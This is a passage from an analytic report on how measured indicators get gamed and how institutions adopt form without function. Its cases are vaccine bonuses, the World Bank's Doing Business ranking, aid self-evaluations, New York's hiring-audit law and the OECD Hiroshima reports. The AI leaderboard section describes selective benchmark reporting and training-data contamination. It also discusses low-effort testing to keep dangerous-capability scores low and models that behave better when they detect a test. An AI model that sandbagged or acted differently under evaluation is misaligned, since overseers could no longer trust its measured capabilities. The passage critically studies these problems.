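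The arithmetic assumes that whoever lies also pays the penalty, which is often untrue. In Kenya, a head teacher could gain a teacher for the school by adding names to a register, while a penalty on the ministry would barely affect that school. To prevent this, either the penalty would have to fall on the head teacher or the ministry would have to check the registers itself.

### When every report is true

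Audits do not help when people report accurately but neglect work that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a rate for measured performance, and finds each additional hour of work more tiring than the last, whichever task it goes to. Raising the rate for one task may make the worker try harder overall, but it also draws effort away from the other tasks.

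For example, a nurse might have ten hours to divide between giving injections and looking after the vaccine refrigerator. Vaccine protects people only if it is both kept cold and injected, so the value of the work can be modeled as the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. Five hours on each gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the ministry then pays a bonus for injections only, the nurse might move to eight hours on injections and two on the refrigerator. The indicator, measured in injection hours, rises from 5 to 8, or 60 percent, so the monthly report would show a large improvement even though the value of the work falls from 25 to 16, or 36 percent.

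The loss depends on two assumptions. The first is that the two tasks need each other. If the value were the sum of the hours, both divisions would give ten and nothing would be lost. The second is that the nurse works the same total hours in both cases. If the bonus persuaded the nurse to work twelve hours, nine on injections and three on the refrigerator, the value would rise to 27. The indicator would still exaggerate the gain, rising 80 percent while the value rose 8 percent. People who defend payment by results usually expect a real gain like this.

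Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured ones should be. The best contract can be a fixed wage, even when one part of the job is easy to measure. They applied this to a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach whatever the tests covered. A fixed wage works only if people do a reasonable job without a bonus, which is more plausible for some jobs than others. Where they don't, an employer can divide the work, paying one person a bonus for the countable tasks and another a salary for the rest, such as looking after the clinic's refrigerator.

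Effort shifts in this way at African statistics offices. Donors often pay for survey fieldwork and daily allowances but not for salaries. According to the Center for Global Development's working group, this gives staff a reason to prolong fieldwork and to put donors' surveys ahead of basic national records, such as those of births and deaths. Effort shifts even though nothing in the surveys is false. Long lists of compulsory indicators, like USAID's, take up staff time in a similar way.

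Gavi's later bonus scheme had the same weakness. Schäferhoff, Yamey and colleagues (2018), in *Review of Gavi's Performance-Based Funding (PBF) Component*, warned that rewarding higher national coverage might lead governments to give remote districts even less attention, because children there are the hardest to reach. They inferred this risk from the incentives, although some governments said the scheme had made them pay more attention to neglected areas. Gavi measured how evenly vaccination was spread across districts, but it used that measure only for countries that already had high coverage.

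### The World Bank's ranking of countries

Sometimes the pressure falls on the people who turn facts into a score, even though those who report the facts do nothing wrong. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their laws and procedures made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rankings, and the Bank depended on those governments for its capital.

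Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, a report by outside lawyers for the World Bank's board, reconstructed how the Bank handled China's ranking. In October 2017 the final draft of *Doing Business 2018* put China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. Chinese officials had been complaining that the ranking ignored their reforms, and the Bank was in delicate negotiations over a capital increase. Aides to the Bank's president asked the team what would happen if Hong Kong's data counted as part of China's. China would have come 70th, but senior managers ruled this out for political reasons. They then considered scoring China by the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of the average of the two, which would have lifted other countries as well.

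Finally, a few team leaders looked for entries that were reasonably open to question and that they could change with little effect on other countries. They changed three, including one on a Chinese secured-loan law whose effect experts disagreed about. China rose to 78th, its rank the year before. Two years later, Jordan was leading the list of most improved countries, and a director at the Bank sent an employee there to check whether its reforms were real. The employee reported that the data were correct, but the team then raised Saudi Arabia's score until it passed Jordan's.

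The investigators said Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, was directly involved in the effort to raise China's ranking. Georgieva disagreed with the findings, according to AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021). The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of impropriety.

People inside the World Bank reported irregularities in the data for its Doing Business report in June 2020. In December the Bank published corrections for four countries and still planned a new edition (World Bank, 2020). In September 2021 it ended the report instead (World Bank, 2021).

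An auditor who examined the entry on secured loans would have found a defensible judgement. The timing and direction of the changes were more revealing, since every change made to China's data after the team approved the final report helped China. The Bank's own reviewers looked for such late changes by checking five editions for anything staff had altered after the formal data review. Anyone who compiles an index could log these changes from the start. According to the World Bank's *General Methodology* for the successor index, B-READY, the Bank now publishes detailed data and wants others to be able to reproduce the results. Outsiders can use the data to check the calculations, but may still have trouble spotting a judgement made under pressure.

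National statistics offices face similar pressure, though it is harder to document. In Cameroon, the official price index implied inflation of 3.1 percent a year between 1996 and 2001, while household surveys implied 4.6 percent. Poverty fell by 14 percentage points when calculated with the official index, but by a little under 10 when calculated with the surveys. The Center for Global Development's working group said that innocent errors or different methods might explain the gap. It also noted that only 12 of the African Union's 54 members had autonomous statistics offices, so in most member countries the government controlled the people who compiled the figures on its own record.

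### AI leaderboards and known tests

AI developers compete on benchmarks, and a high score attracts customers, investors and staff. They can mislead people without falsifying a score by running a test many times, or on many versions of a model, and publishing only the best result.

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors to choose the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the true value through luck alone. If the versions really differ, picking the best is ordinary engineering, but luck still inflates the winner's score on average. The site could remove this bias by discarding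 the old votes and scoring the chosen version again on new ones.

A version made for the test can also perform very differently from the product. Meta entered a Llama 4 model tuned for conversation, which ranked second in April 2025. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when the site added it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* was written partly by researchers at Cohere, which competes with Meta, and the site's operators disputed some of its findings, but the difference between the two Llama models does not depend on the paper's analysis.

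Test scores can also mislead because the questions and answers can end up in the text from which models learn. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real programming faults, was among the most quoted measures of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, having found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some of the tasks or the original programmers' solutions. This could happen without cheating, because the faults came from public software projects, which AI developers collect in bulk as training material. The scores therefore partly measured memory, and readers could not tell how much. Some models may also distort results by behaving better in tests than in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish between the two.

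Those who write AI tests can also depend on the companies they test. The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI. Many outsiders learned only around the start of 2025 that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI kept a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see. This is weaker evidence of gaming than the *Doing Business* case, where investigators found altered data.

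Developers want high scores on coding tests, but they may want low scores on safety tests, because a high score for helping with cyberattacks could oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. The easiest way to get a low score is to make few attempts and use no specialist tools. The reported results would all be true, so an issuer who counted the models tested would see nothing wrong, just as the ministry saw nothing wrong with the nurse's injections. The issuer would also have to ask for measures of the effort behind each result, such as the number of attempts and the hours skilled testers spent.

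### Checking against a second source

Independent samples are the most direct defence against false reports. In 2014 Gavi required two household surveys every five years, along with independent checks on official data. A government whose figures differed by more than 5 percent had to explain the difference and plan improvements. Fan and McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, welcomed the new rules but asked whether they would make official data more accurate or merely expose the exaggeration. A government can also deliberately overstate its figures by less than the fixed tolerance. In a country with a million infants, an overstatement of just under 5 percentage points adds almost 50,000 children, worth nearly $1 million at the original rate of $20 per child.

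Schäferhoff and colleagues found that the checks hurt the weakest countries most. Between 2014 and 2017, 11 of the 12 countries that started with high coverage earned a bonus, but only 5 of the 19 with lower coverage did. In 2017, half of the refusals were due to poor data alone. Raising the tolerance to 10 percent would have made little difference, because the gaps were much larger. Gavi made exaggeration less profitable, but it also denied bonuses to many of the countries that most needed help.

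Small improvements are also difficult to confirm. If coverage is near 80 percent and a simple random survey covers 1,000 children each year, chance alone can make two surveys differ by about 3.5 percentage points, so surveyors could not reliably tell a real rise of 2 points from chance. To detect it, they would need more than 3,000 children each year, and more still if they chose whole villages at a time, as they usually do to save on travel. Fan and McQueston thought independent verification need not be very expensive. Schäferhoff and colleagues agreed that small surveys could be affordable, but warned that removing almost all risk of exaggeration can take up a huge share of a scheme's budget.

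AI testers can draw a fresh sample more cheaply, by writing new questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about a thousand problems in the style of a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that their training data included the old ones. The strongest models did about as well on both. So exposure to a test in training does not prove that a model's score is inflated, and a fresh sample can show which scores to trust.

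### Hidden and rotating tests

An issuer can go further and keep the questions secret, so that developers cannot tune a model to them, and replace some each year to limit the damage from a leak. The issuer can still publish what the test covers, as examiners do with a syllabus, so that developers know what the rule requires.

When a test is secret, outsiders cannot point out wrong answer keys or questions that have little to do with real cyberattacks. Developers will also object to rules that depend on evidence they cannot examine. A hidden test can also leak through use, because testers who reach a model over the internet send their questions to the developer's computers. To prevent this, testers would need a copy of the model on their own machines, or a developer that agrees not to keep the questions and can prove that it hasn't.

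Rotating test questions makes it harder to compare results over time. If the average score rises from 60 to 70 after half the questions change, the models may have improved or the new questions may be easier. Testers can keep some old questions to link the years, but those are the ones most likely to have leaked. An issuer needs comparable figures to tell whether a rule is working, so it cannot replace all the questions at once.

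### Separating indicators from rewards

The last remedy is to stop tying money to the reported figure. Kenya could have based school grants on an independent count of children, and Gavi could have paid for services without a bonus for each child. An issuer of AI guidelines could collect some figures only to learn from them, and base penalties on a smaller set that it checks thoroughly. Sandefur and Glassman ask for something less drastic, that funders design their payments and data systems together so that nobody profits from a false count. The Center for Global Development's working group likewise did not object to paying per person, provided that somebody verifies the count.

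Separating indicators from payments has drawbacks. Governments that had earned Gavi's later bonuses told Schäferhoff and colleagues that the bonuses had improved their planning, and some of that improvement might disappear with the money. Figures that nobody depends on can also be poor, because the people collecting them have little reason to take care. The data that Gavi's clinics produced before 2000 already differed from the surveys.

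Reputational incentives to game an indicator are harder to remove than financial ones. Governments lobbied for better rankings in the World Bank's *Doing Business* report even though no donor paid them for it. An AI developer that reports its failures in confidence must trust the recipient's promise not to publish them or use them against it. The recipient may be unable to keep that promise if a report reveals a serious danger.

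## Adopting the form without the function

*Form without function*, or box-ticking, means adopting the visible features of a working institution without its ability to do the job. Besides gaming indicators, an organisation can satisfy outsiders by acquiring the things that competent organisations usually have, such as a written policy, a committee or an annual audit. Outsiders look for these features because they can check them in an afternoon, while finding out whether the organisation does its job may take months.

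Suppose the donor behind the measles programme tells every district to appoint a vaccine-storage committee and write a storage policy. One district copies its neighbour's policy and appoints three people who never meet. It truthfully reports to the donor that it has a committee and a policy, but its refrigerator still fails every April. The staff may not mean to deceive anybody. They have done everything the donor asked for and may think this is what good storage involves.

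### How a useful sign stops being useful

A feature can be a good sign of competence until somebody requires it. Suppose 40 of 100 districts keep their vaccine cold. Before a donor requires a written storage policy, 36 of those 40 already have one, because people who take storage seriously tend to write down how they do it. Six of the other 60 also have one. A visitor who finds a policy therefore has an 86 percent chance (36 in 42) of being in a district that keeps its vaccine cold.

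The donor notices the pattern and makes a policy a condition of funding. Now all 40 well-run districts have one, and so do 54 of the others. Only 43 percent of the 94 districts with a policy are well run, so choosing one of them is hardly better than choosing any district at random. Meanwhile, the share of districts with a policy rises from 42 to 94 percent in the donor's records.

The result depends on how easily a badly run district can produce the feature. If the donor had asked for a month of readings from a sealed electronic thermometer, few of the 60 districts could have supplied good readings, but somebody would have had to buy the thermometers and collect the data. The result also depends on whether writing a policy changes anything. If writing one had led 20 of the 54 districts to repair their refrigerators, the requirement would have been well worthwhile. Critics and defenders of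 such requirements disagree mainly about how often they lead to changes like this.

### Isomorphic mimicry

Development scholars call form without function *isomorphic mimicry*. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013) asks why governments gained so little ability to administer anything after working with donors on development for so long. One reason it gives is that governments adopt the outward forms of states that work, and these forms hide a persistent lack of function. The other is "premature load bearing", in which donors routinely expect far more of a new organisation than it can do, undercutting local learning and political support for the reform. The two problems probably reinforce each other, since an organisation given an impossible task can still produce the paperwork for it.

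Aid conditions can make this worse by encouraging governments to imitate and discouraging them from experimenting, according to *The Development Process*, a brief from UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's development economics institute. A finance ministry can expect credit for copying an accounting law its donors already approve of, but if it tries its own method, it may fail and lose the aid. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock propose a remedy they call problem-driven iterative adaptation, which starts from a local problem instead of a foreign model.

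The best-known evidence comes from Andrews's 2010 comparison of 31 African countries that had reformed how they budget and account for public money. Their governments had gone further in writing new laws and procedures than in following them, and they drew up budgets better than they carried them out. The reforms were also nearly identical across countries. *Of institutions and butterflies* (2013), a note from the British development think tank ODI, points out that rich countries manage their budgets in quite different ways, so a sound analysis of what each African country needed could not have produced such uniformity.

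The gap between law and practice has more than one possible explanation, though. A parliament can pass a law in a year, while accountants may need ten to change their habits. A comparison at one date can't distinguish countries where practice is slowly catching up from countries where it has stopped improving. That would require measuring the same countries again to see whether the gap had narrowed.

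*Aiming at the Wrong Targets* (Buntaine, Parks and Buch, 2017) examines an earlier step, the choice of targets. It finds that governments that depend on concessional finance, meaning grants and loans on easier terms than banks offer, tend to choose targets about how institutions are organised rather than whether they solve the problem. A missed target may endanger the next loan, and a government can be sure of creating an environment agency by the deadline, while cleaner rivers depend on factories, farmers and rain. This finding is better evidence for the theory than Andrews's comparison, because it connects the preference for form with dependence on outside money. Still, a target about organisation can be an honest first step, since a country without an environment agency has to create one before it can make it work well.

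### Can the form come first?

In biology, mimicry helps animals survive. *Development* (Public Finance Focus, 2012) gives the example of an edible butterfly that avoids being eaten because it resembles a less edible one. Sociologists of organisations, notably Walter Powell and Paul DiMaggio, took up the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. It only later came to mean something harmful in development policy. In the earlier, sociological view, an organisation that looks respectable survives, and may use the money and time it gains to become competent.

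This could happen in several ways. Once a law exists, citizens can go to court when officials ignore it. Staff who have to write a policy may notice that nobody is responsible for the refrigerator. And a published document, however empty, gives outsiders something to check. New York City's law on hiring software shows how much publication can achieve, and how much it depends on somebody checking what is published.

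### New York's law on hiring software

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post the audit results on their websites and tell applicants about the software.

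The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the *impact ratio* for women is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and need not do anything about the software. The drafters expected publicity to make selection fairer, because applicants could avoid unfair employers, and employers and software makers would want better figures.

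About five months after the law took effect, researchers and 155 student investigators posing as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, or about 5 and 3 percent. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other employers broke the law, a condition the researchers call "null compliance". The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and each employer decides for itself whether it does. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different legal duties. An employer with nothing on its website might use no such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might have done the audit and withheld it. Some may have sent their notices by email, where the students would not have seen them.

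Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring software may be that fair, since its makers know the threshold and have good reason to aim for it. Or employers with bad results may not publish them. Suppose 100 employers use such software and 30 have ratios below 0.8. If 15 of the 70 with good ratios publish but only one of the 30 with bad ratios does, 15 of the 16 published reports will show good results, and readers will conclude that the problem is rare.

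Employers have a financial motive not to publish their ratios. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case built on a published ratio could cost much more. The employers it is most important to reach can therefore lose more money by complying than by breaking the law.

Even a published ratio can be hard to interpret. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave it unclear whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. Two honest auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same employer. Auditors must also leave out anyone whose sex or ethnicity is not on record, because the rules forbid them to infer it.

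### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by waiting for complaints, which is a poor way to find employers who ignore the law. Applicants learn about the software mainly from the notice, so the people best placed to complain are those whose employers have already obeyed part of the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints and that three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to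 take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The two accounts of the audit agree, though both come from firms that sell advice to employers and gain from alarming them.

The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Some may prove lawful when investigated, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. DLA Piper adds that the department had a formal enforcement workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but had used neither. The department therefore also had form without function, since its hotline, procedure and review uncovered hardly any violations.

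The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because its hotline lost most of the test complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling, staff training and demonstrations of the software. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found. It cited limited resources for declining these steps, which would have revealed the most about whether the law works. Sources disagree about its powers. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives it no authority to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the state's auditors concluded that it had this authority and rarely used it.

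WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that the mayor has since enlarged the department's budget, staff and technical capacity, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

This history partly supports the form-first view. The state's auditors could find 17 potential violations only because 32 companies had published something. But more than two years passed before anyone reported them, and this kind of check missed companies that had published nothing, so it exposed only those that had made some effort to comply.

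New York City's oversight of its own software has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reported in August on a review in which the state Comptroller criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson answered that the latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may have become more candid, or they may only have bought more software. The count also does not show whether anyone has examined the tools for harm.

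### The Hiroshima reports

Organisations choose whether to take part in the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025 at the request of the G7. The framework's questions cover how organisations test models, protect them and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed 24 of the first 25 reports, along with 110 survey responses and a set of interviews. The framework's first version had 39 mostly open questions and no page limit, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some organisations wrote about the whole company and others partly about particular models, which made the reports hard to compare. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates.

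Many of the questions invited this because they asked whether an organisation did something, not how. Some of the developers under the heaviest public scrutiny could have written the most, but they gave few details and referred readers to their published policies. A linked page can change after the report appears, so a reader may later find something different from what the developer reported.

Yet Bogen and colleagues also found that preparing a report could help staff clarify who was responsible for what, consolidate scattered policies and notice gaps. This is the most direct evidence here that writing things down can improve practice, but it comes largely from the accounts of people who volunteered to take part, and it doesn't show how many gaps the organisations closed.

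The OECD replaced the questionnaire in May 2026. Version 2.0 has a simpler structure for small companies and distinguishes organisations that build models from those that build applications or only use them. OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Paris's public transport operator and a preparatory school. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, 31 reports arrived between June and September, compared with 25 in the whole of 2025. The easier form might account for much of the increase, and the number of reports measures output rather than outcomes.

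Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. If 28 of 31 organisations tick a box to say they do *red teaming*, in which people attack a model before release to find its weaknesses, the OECD can compare that figure with next year's. But a company that hired two people for an afternoon ticks the same box as one that hired 50 for a month. Free text can show the difference if the company chooses to give its hours, methods and findings, but it can also be filled with vague sentences that would be true of almost any company.

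Tick boxes and written answers work better together than either does alone. A tick is a definite claim that can turn out to be false, while a vague paragraph is seldom definite enough to be false. The written answer shows whether the company has done anything to justify the tick. A box can also separate current practice from plans, provided the question asks only about current practice. But even full answers in both formats won't show that red teaming made the model safer. To judge that, readers would need to know what the testers found and what the company did about it.

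The OECD does not check whether organisations' answers under the Hiroshima AI reporting framework are true. *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that staff confirm only that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The OECD then displays the organisation's name and logo on its website, with a warning that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. It may remove an organisation that reported inaccurately or acted against its own report. But since it doesn't look for inaccuracies, it would have to learn of them from others, such as journalists, rivals or whistleblowers.

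### Three tests of function

If a badly run organisation can meet a requirement as easily as a well-run one, meeting it reveals nothing about how well an organisation is run. An outsider should therefore ask whether an organisation can fail the requirement, and whether it can fail on the point that matters. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers to publish the results of bias audits of their hiring software, but an employer can comply even if the results show that the software discriminates.

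The next test is whether anyone *has* failed. A record without failures may mean that everybody complies or that nobody checks. If one in five published bias audits had a fault, a competent reviewer who read 32 of them would have less than a 1% chance of finding at most one faulty audit. New York's department found one, so either faults were rare or the reviewer missed them, and the second review suggests the latter. An issuer can check whether its reviewers miss faults without a second review by planting cases, as the state's auditors did with their test calls. It could add five deliberately faulty reports to a batch and count how many its staff catch.

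The last test is whether the requirement changed a decision, for example by leading an employer to drop a tool or a developer to postpone a release. An organisation can pass the first two tests and fail this one. The aid programmes and AI rules give quite different results.

| Requirement | Can anyone fail it? | Has anyone failed it? | Did a decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavi's checks on official vaccination figures, from 2014 | Yes, if the figures differ too much from surveys. | Yes. In 2017 poor data alone caused half of the refused bonuses. | Yes. Gavi withheld the money. |
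| The growth-chart test for Bangladesh's nutrition workers | Yes, by misreading the charts. | Yes. Most of them failed. | No. The World Bank's team expanded the programme on the old model. |
| Local Law 144 | Yes, by not publishing, but not by having a low impact ratio. | The city found one problem and the state at least 17 potential ones. | Unknown. Researchers could not tell whether discrimination had fallen. |
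| The Hiroshima reports | Yes, by reporting late, incompletely or falsely. | Unknown for false answers, because the OECD does not check them. | Perhaps. Preparing a report has helped some organisations find gaps. |

A requirement can work without producing any visible failures. A developer who knows that a test is coming may fix the model first, so nobody fails and no release is delayed. Whoever issued the requirement can check for this by asking to see earlier versions of the model and what the developer changed. Tests of whether a requirement works can also be gamed. If regulators came to value rules that people fail, they could produce a few token failures each year, and companies could offer a minor decision that they would have changed anyway.

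A requirement that nearly everybody fails is also a poor one, because an organisation that cannot do the work has a strong reason to imitate it. Premature load bearing, as Pritchett and colleagues describe it, begins with such demands. A small company that must run the same tests as OpenAI would probably buy a standard report and file it. This is a reason to give small companies a simpler questionnaire, as the OECD has done, as long as it still requires something that a careless company could not supply.

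## Why staff and companies under-report their own failures

The people who run a programme are usually the first to know that it is failing, but they often have the most to lose by reporting it. Aid agencies still rely on *self-evaluations*, which are assessments by the people responsible for an activity, because no outsider can follow thousands of projects day by day. An independent check of a self-evaluation is called *validation*. The World Bank has required self-evaluations of its projects since 1976, and other agencies have copied its system. AI developers now publish assessments of their own models too, and at least one has had a stronger reason than aid staff to avoid bad news.

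### From status report to second rating

Suppose the World Bank had lent the health ministry the money for the measles programme. Every six months, the Bank's team leader would file a status report with a short narrative, the latest figures for each indicator, and several ratings, including one for how likely the programme is to achieve its objectives. Senior managers use these ratings to find "problem projects" and ask what the team is doing about them. The team should also hold a mid-term review, where it can propose changes to the plan.

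After a project closes, Bank staff have six months to write a completion report. They compare what happened with the agreed objectives and rate the outcome on a six-point scale from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) then validates the report. According to the *IEG Annual Report 2025*, reviewers study the report's evidence, interview the last team leader and assign their own ratings by the same criteria. They do this for every completed project, and finished 307 reviews in fiscal year 2025.

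The Bank counts a *downgrade* when the reviewers rate a project lower than its team did. It also tracks the *net disconnect*, the percentage of projects that reviewers rate unsatisfactory minus the percentage that teams rated unsatisfactory in their last status reports. If teams rate 15 projects in 100 unsatisfactory and reviewers rate 30 unsatisfactory, the net disconnect is 15 points. Managers watch this figure and press teams to keep it low.

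A gap between a team's rating of its project and the reviewers' rating can arise without dishonesty. Reviewers also consider whether the project was relevant and efficient, which the rating in the status report does not cover, and a team may be sincerely too hopeful. Inadequate evidence of results was a factor in 70 percent of downgrades. A measles team that immunised most of the children but never did the survey to prove it might lose a point, and so might a team that immunised few and hid the fact, though only the second deceived anyone. The World Bank called a related indicator the "candor gap", and *Behind the Mirror*, its evaluation department's 2016 study of the whole system, criticised that name.

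### Warnings that come late or never

Status reports should reveal trouble while there is still time to act. In 2016 the Bank labeled about a fifth of its active investment projects "problem projects". Yet about 23 percent of the projects that ended with unsatisfactory ratings had never received that label. The Bank also had a milder label, "potential problem project", but only 1 percent of the problem projects that closed between the 2009 and 2014 fiscal years had ever received it. One interviewee compared the system to a traffic light that goes from green straight to red.

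The World Bank's evaluators cite a 2014 study in which Geli, Kraay and Nobakht compared project teams' ratings of their own projects with a simple statistical model, which used only facts that anyone could observe early in a project's life. The model identified between 40 and 46 percent of the projects that later received unsatisfactory ratings. The teams' ratings identified 3 percent of them during the first quarter of a project's life and 17 percent during the second. These figures don't count false alarms, so the model may be less useful than they suggest. Still, the teams had at least as much information about their projects as the model used, and little of it reached their ratings.

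Some team leaders told the evaluators that they hesitated to raise a flag because it brought pointed questions and extra work without any extra help. A team leader also has little to gain from an early warning if they expect the problem to take a long time to fix. In a farming project in Mozambique, more than two years passed between the mid-term review and final approval of the changes it recommended. The government took over a year to request them, and the Bank then had to follow its own procedures.

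### What staff said about rewards

The evaluators interviewed 110 managers and staff of the World Bank Group and 14 people at partner agencies, and ran workshops in which staff managed fictional projects. They found that staff mostly filed the reports the Bank required but seldom used them. They attributed this to too much attention to ratings, more attention to the volume of lending than to results, and a low opinion of the knowledge in the reports.

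Teams wrote their reports defensively because managers cared about ratings and disconnects. Reviewers also judged a project mainly against objectives set years earlier, unless the Bank had formally changed them. This gave teams a reason to avoid experiments whose results nobody could promise in advance.

Prestige at the World Bank Group came mostly from getting new projects approved. Several interviewees described admitting that a project was going badly as exposing one's dirty laundry. Of the 41 people with whom the evaluators discussed rewards, 31 said that the organisation did not reward staff for rescuing a troubled project or writing an honest evaluation. The complaint was especially common at the International Finance Corporation, the part of the Group that invests in private companies, where 12 of 17 interviewees saw no incentive to take self-evaluation seriously.

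The knowledge in the reports usually came too late to be useful. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Learning from Evaluation*, a blog post about the study, gives the median time between a project's approval and the review of its completion report as nine years. The lessons were often generic and rarely covered the Bank's own mistakes, such as how it came to approve a weak project. The Bank also relied heavily on consultants to write completion reports, so staff could see how little the task mattered. These causes probably reinforce each other. If colleagues don't read a report to learn from it, its author writes only for the rating, which makes the report even less worth reading.

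The evaluators had a stake in the findings, because their department does the validation that staff complained about. They hired outside consultants to code the interviews, published the criticism of their own department and accepted some of the responsibility. The interviewees were not a random sample of Bank staff, and people may exaggerate when explaining why they dislike paperwork. But the ratings data, which do not depend on anyone's opinion, show the same reluctance to report trouble.

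### Management's reply

The World Bank's management accepted all five of the evaluators' recommendations but thought the evaluators had played down their own role. In its response, printed with the study, management said that validation itself affects how candid and useful self-evaluations are. Common criteria still leave room for judgement, and when teams and reviewers cannot agree, the rating is normally downgraded. Staff learn to expect this and write their self-evaluations accordingly.

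Management also doubted that one instrument could serve accountability and learning equally well. It considered the completion report essential for accountability and hard to replace, but thought staff could learn in other ways, such as peer reviews of project plans and case studies. When readers made a similar point about informal learning, the Independent Evaluation Group replied that knowledge passed on by word of mouth is lost when people leave and reaches only those with the right contacts.

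Management was probably right that validation makes staff defensive, but weakening it would leave the Bank with little besides the teams' own ratings, which early on missed 97 percent of the eventual failures. It would be better to keep validation and give staff less reason to fear it.

### What the reform changed

The Bank reformed its completion reports in 2017. According to the Independent Evaluation Group's record of the follow-up, the new version has fewer ratings, a simpler section for lessons and clearer guidelines. The board also let regional vice-presidents approve changes to a project's objectives, which had previously needed the board's consent, and let governments divide long projects into phases. These reforms dealt with the slow procedures and some of the preoccupation with ratings, but did little about the prestige of new lending. The evaluators welcomed the changes but thought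 that turning the reports into a tool for learning would take "much more than changes to tools and processes".

The share of World Bank projects with outcomes rated moderately satisfactory or better rose from 68 percent for those that closed in fiscal year 2013 to 83 percent for 2020 and 84 percent for 2023, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024*. The 2023 figure is probably slightly too high, because reviewers had not yet finished every project and the ones they review first tend to score higher.

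The reform cannot explain most of this rise. The share had already reached 81 percent for projects that closed in the year to June 2017, when the new format was only just coming into use (World Bank 2020). The evaluators credit better project design and supervision, along with good economic conditions in several large borrowing countries. Their own method also contributes, because reviewers mark a project down when evidence is missing, so better data can raise its rating even if the project is no better. The share of projects with monitoring rated at least "substantial" rose from 29 percent in 2013 to 64 percent in 2023.

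Higher ratings are also weak evidence that staff have become more honest. The rate at which teams and reviewers disagree is a better guide. For about 60 percent of the projects that closed between the 2007 and 2018 fiscal years, the team's last rating of its own monitoring differed from the reviewers' rating. Most of those projects closed before the reform, so the figure is a baseline for judging it. In December 2025, *For the ‘outcomes reflex’ to become a World Bank norm* (Gungadurdoss and O’Brien, 2025) still argued that the Bank had to align its incentives for its new emphasis on outcomes to last.

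### When a company has to declare its own model dangerous

AI developers publish several kinds of self-evaluation. A *system card* accompanies a new model and describes the company's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's risk reports cover all of its public models and some that it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead with them. They resemble the Bank's completion reports, but they are not routinely validated. Anthropic must submit a report for outside review only if it has both removed a significant amount of text and the model meets a very high standard, such as being able to replace large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security. For most models, therefore, readers have no second rating to compare with the company's.

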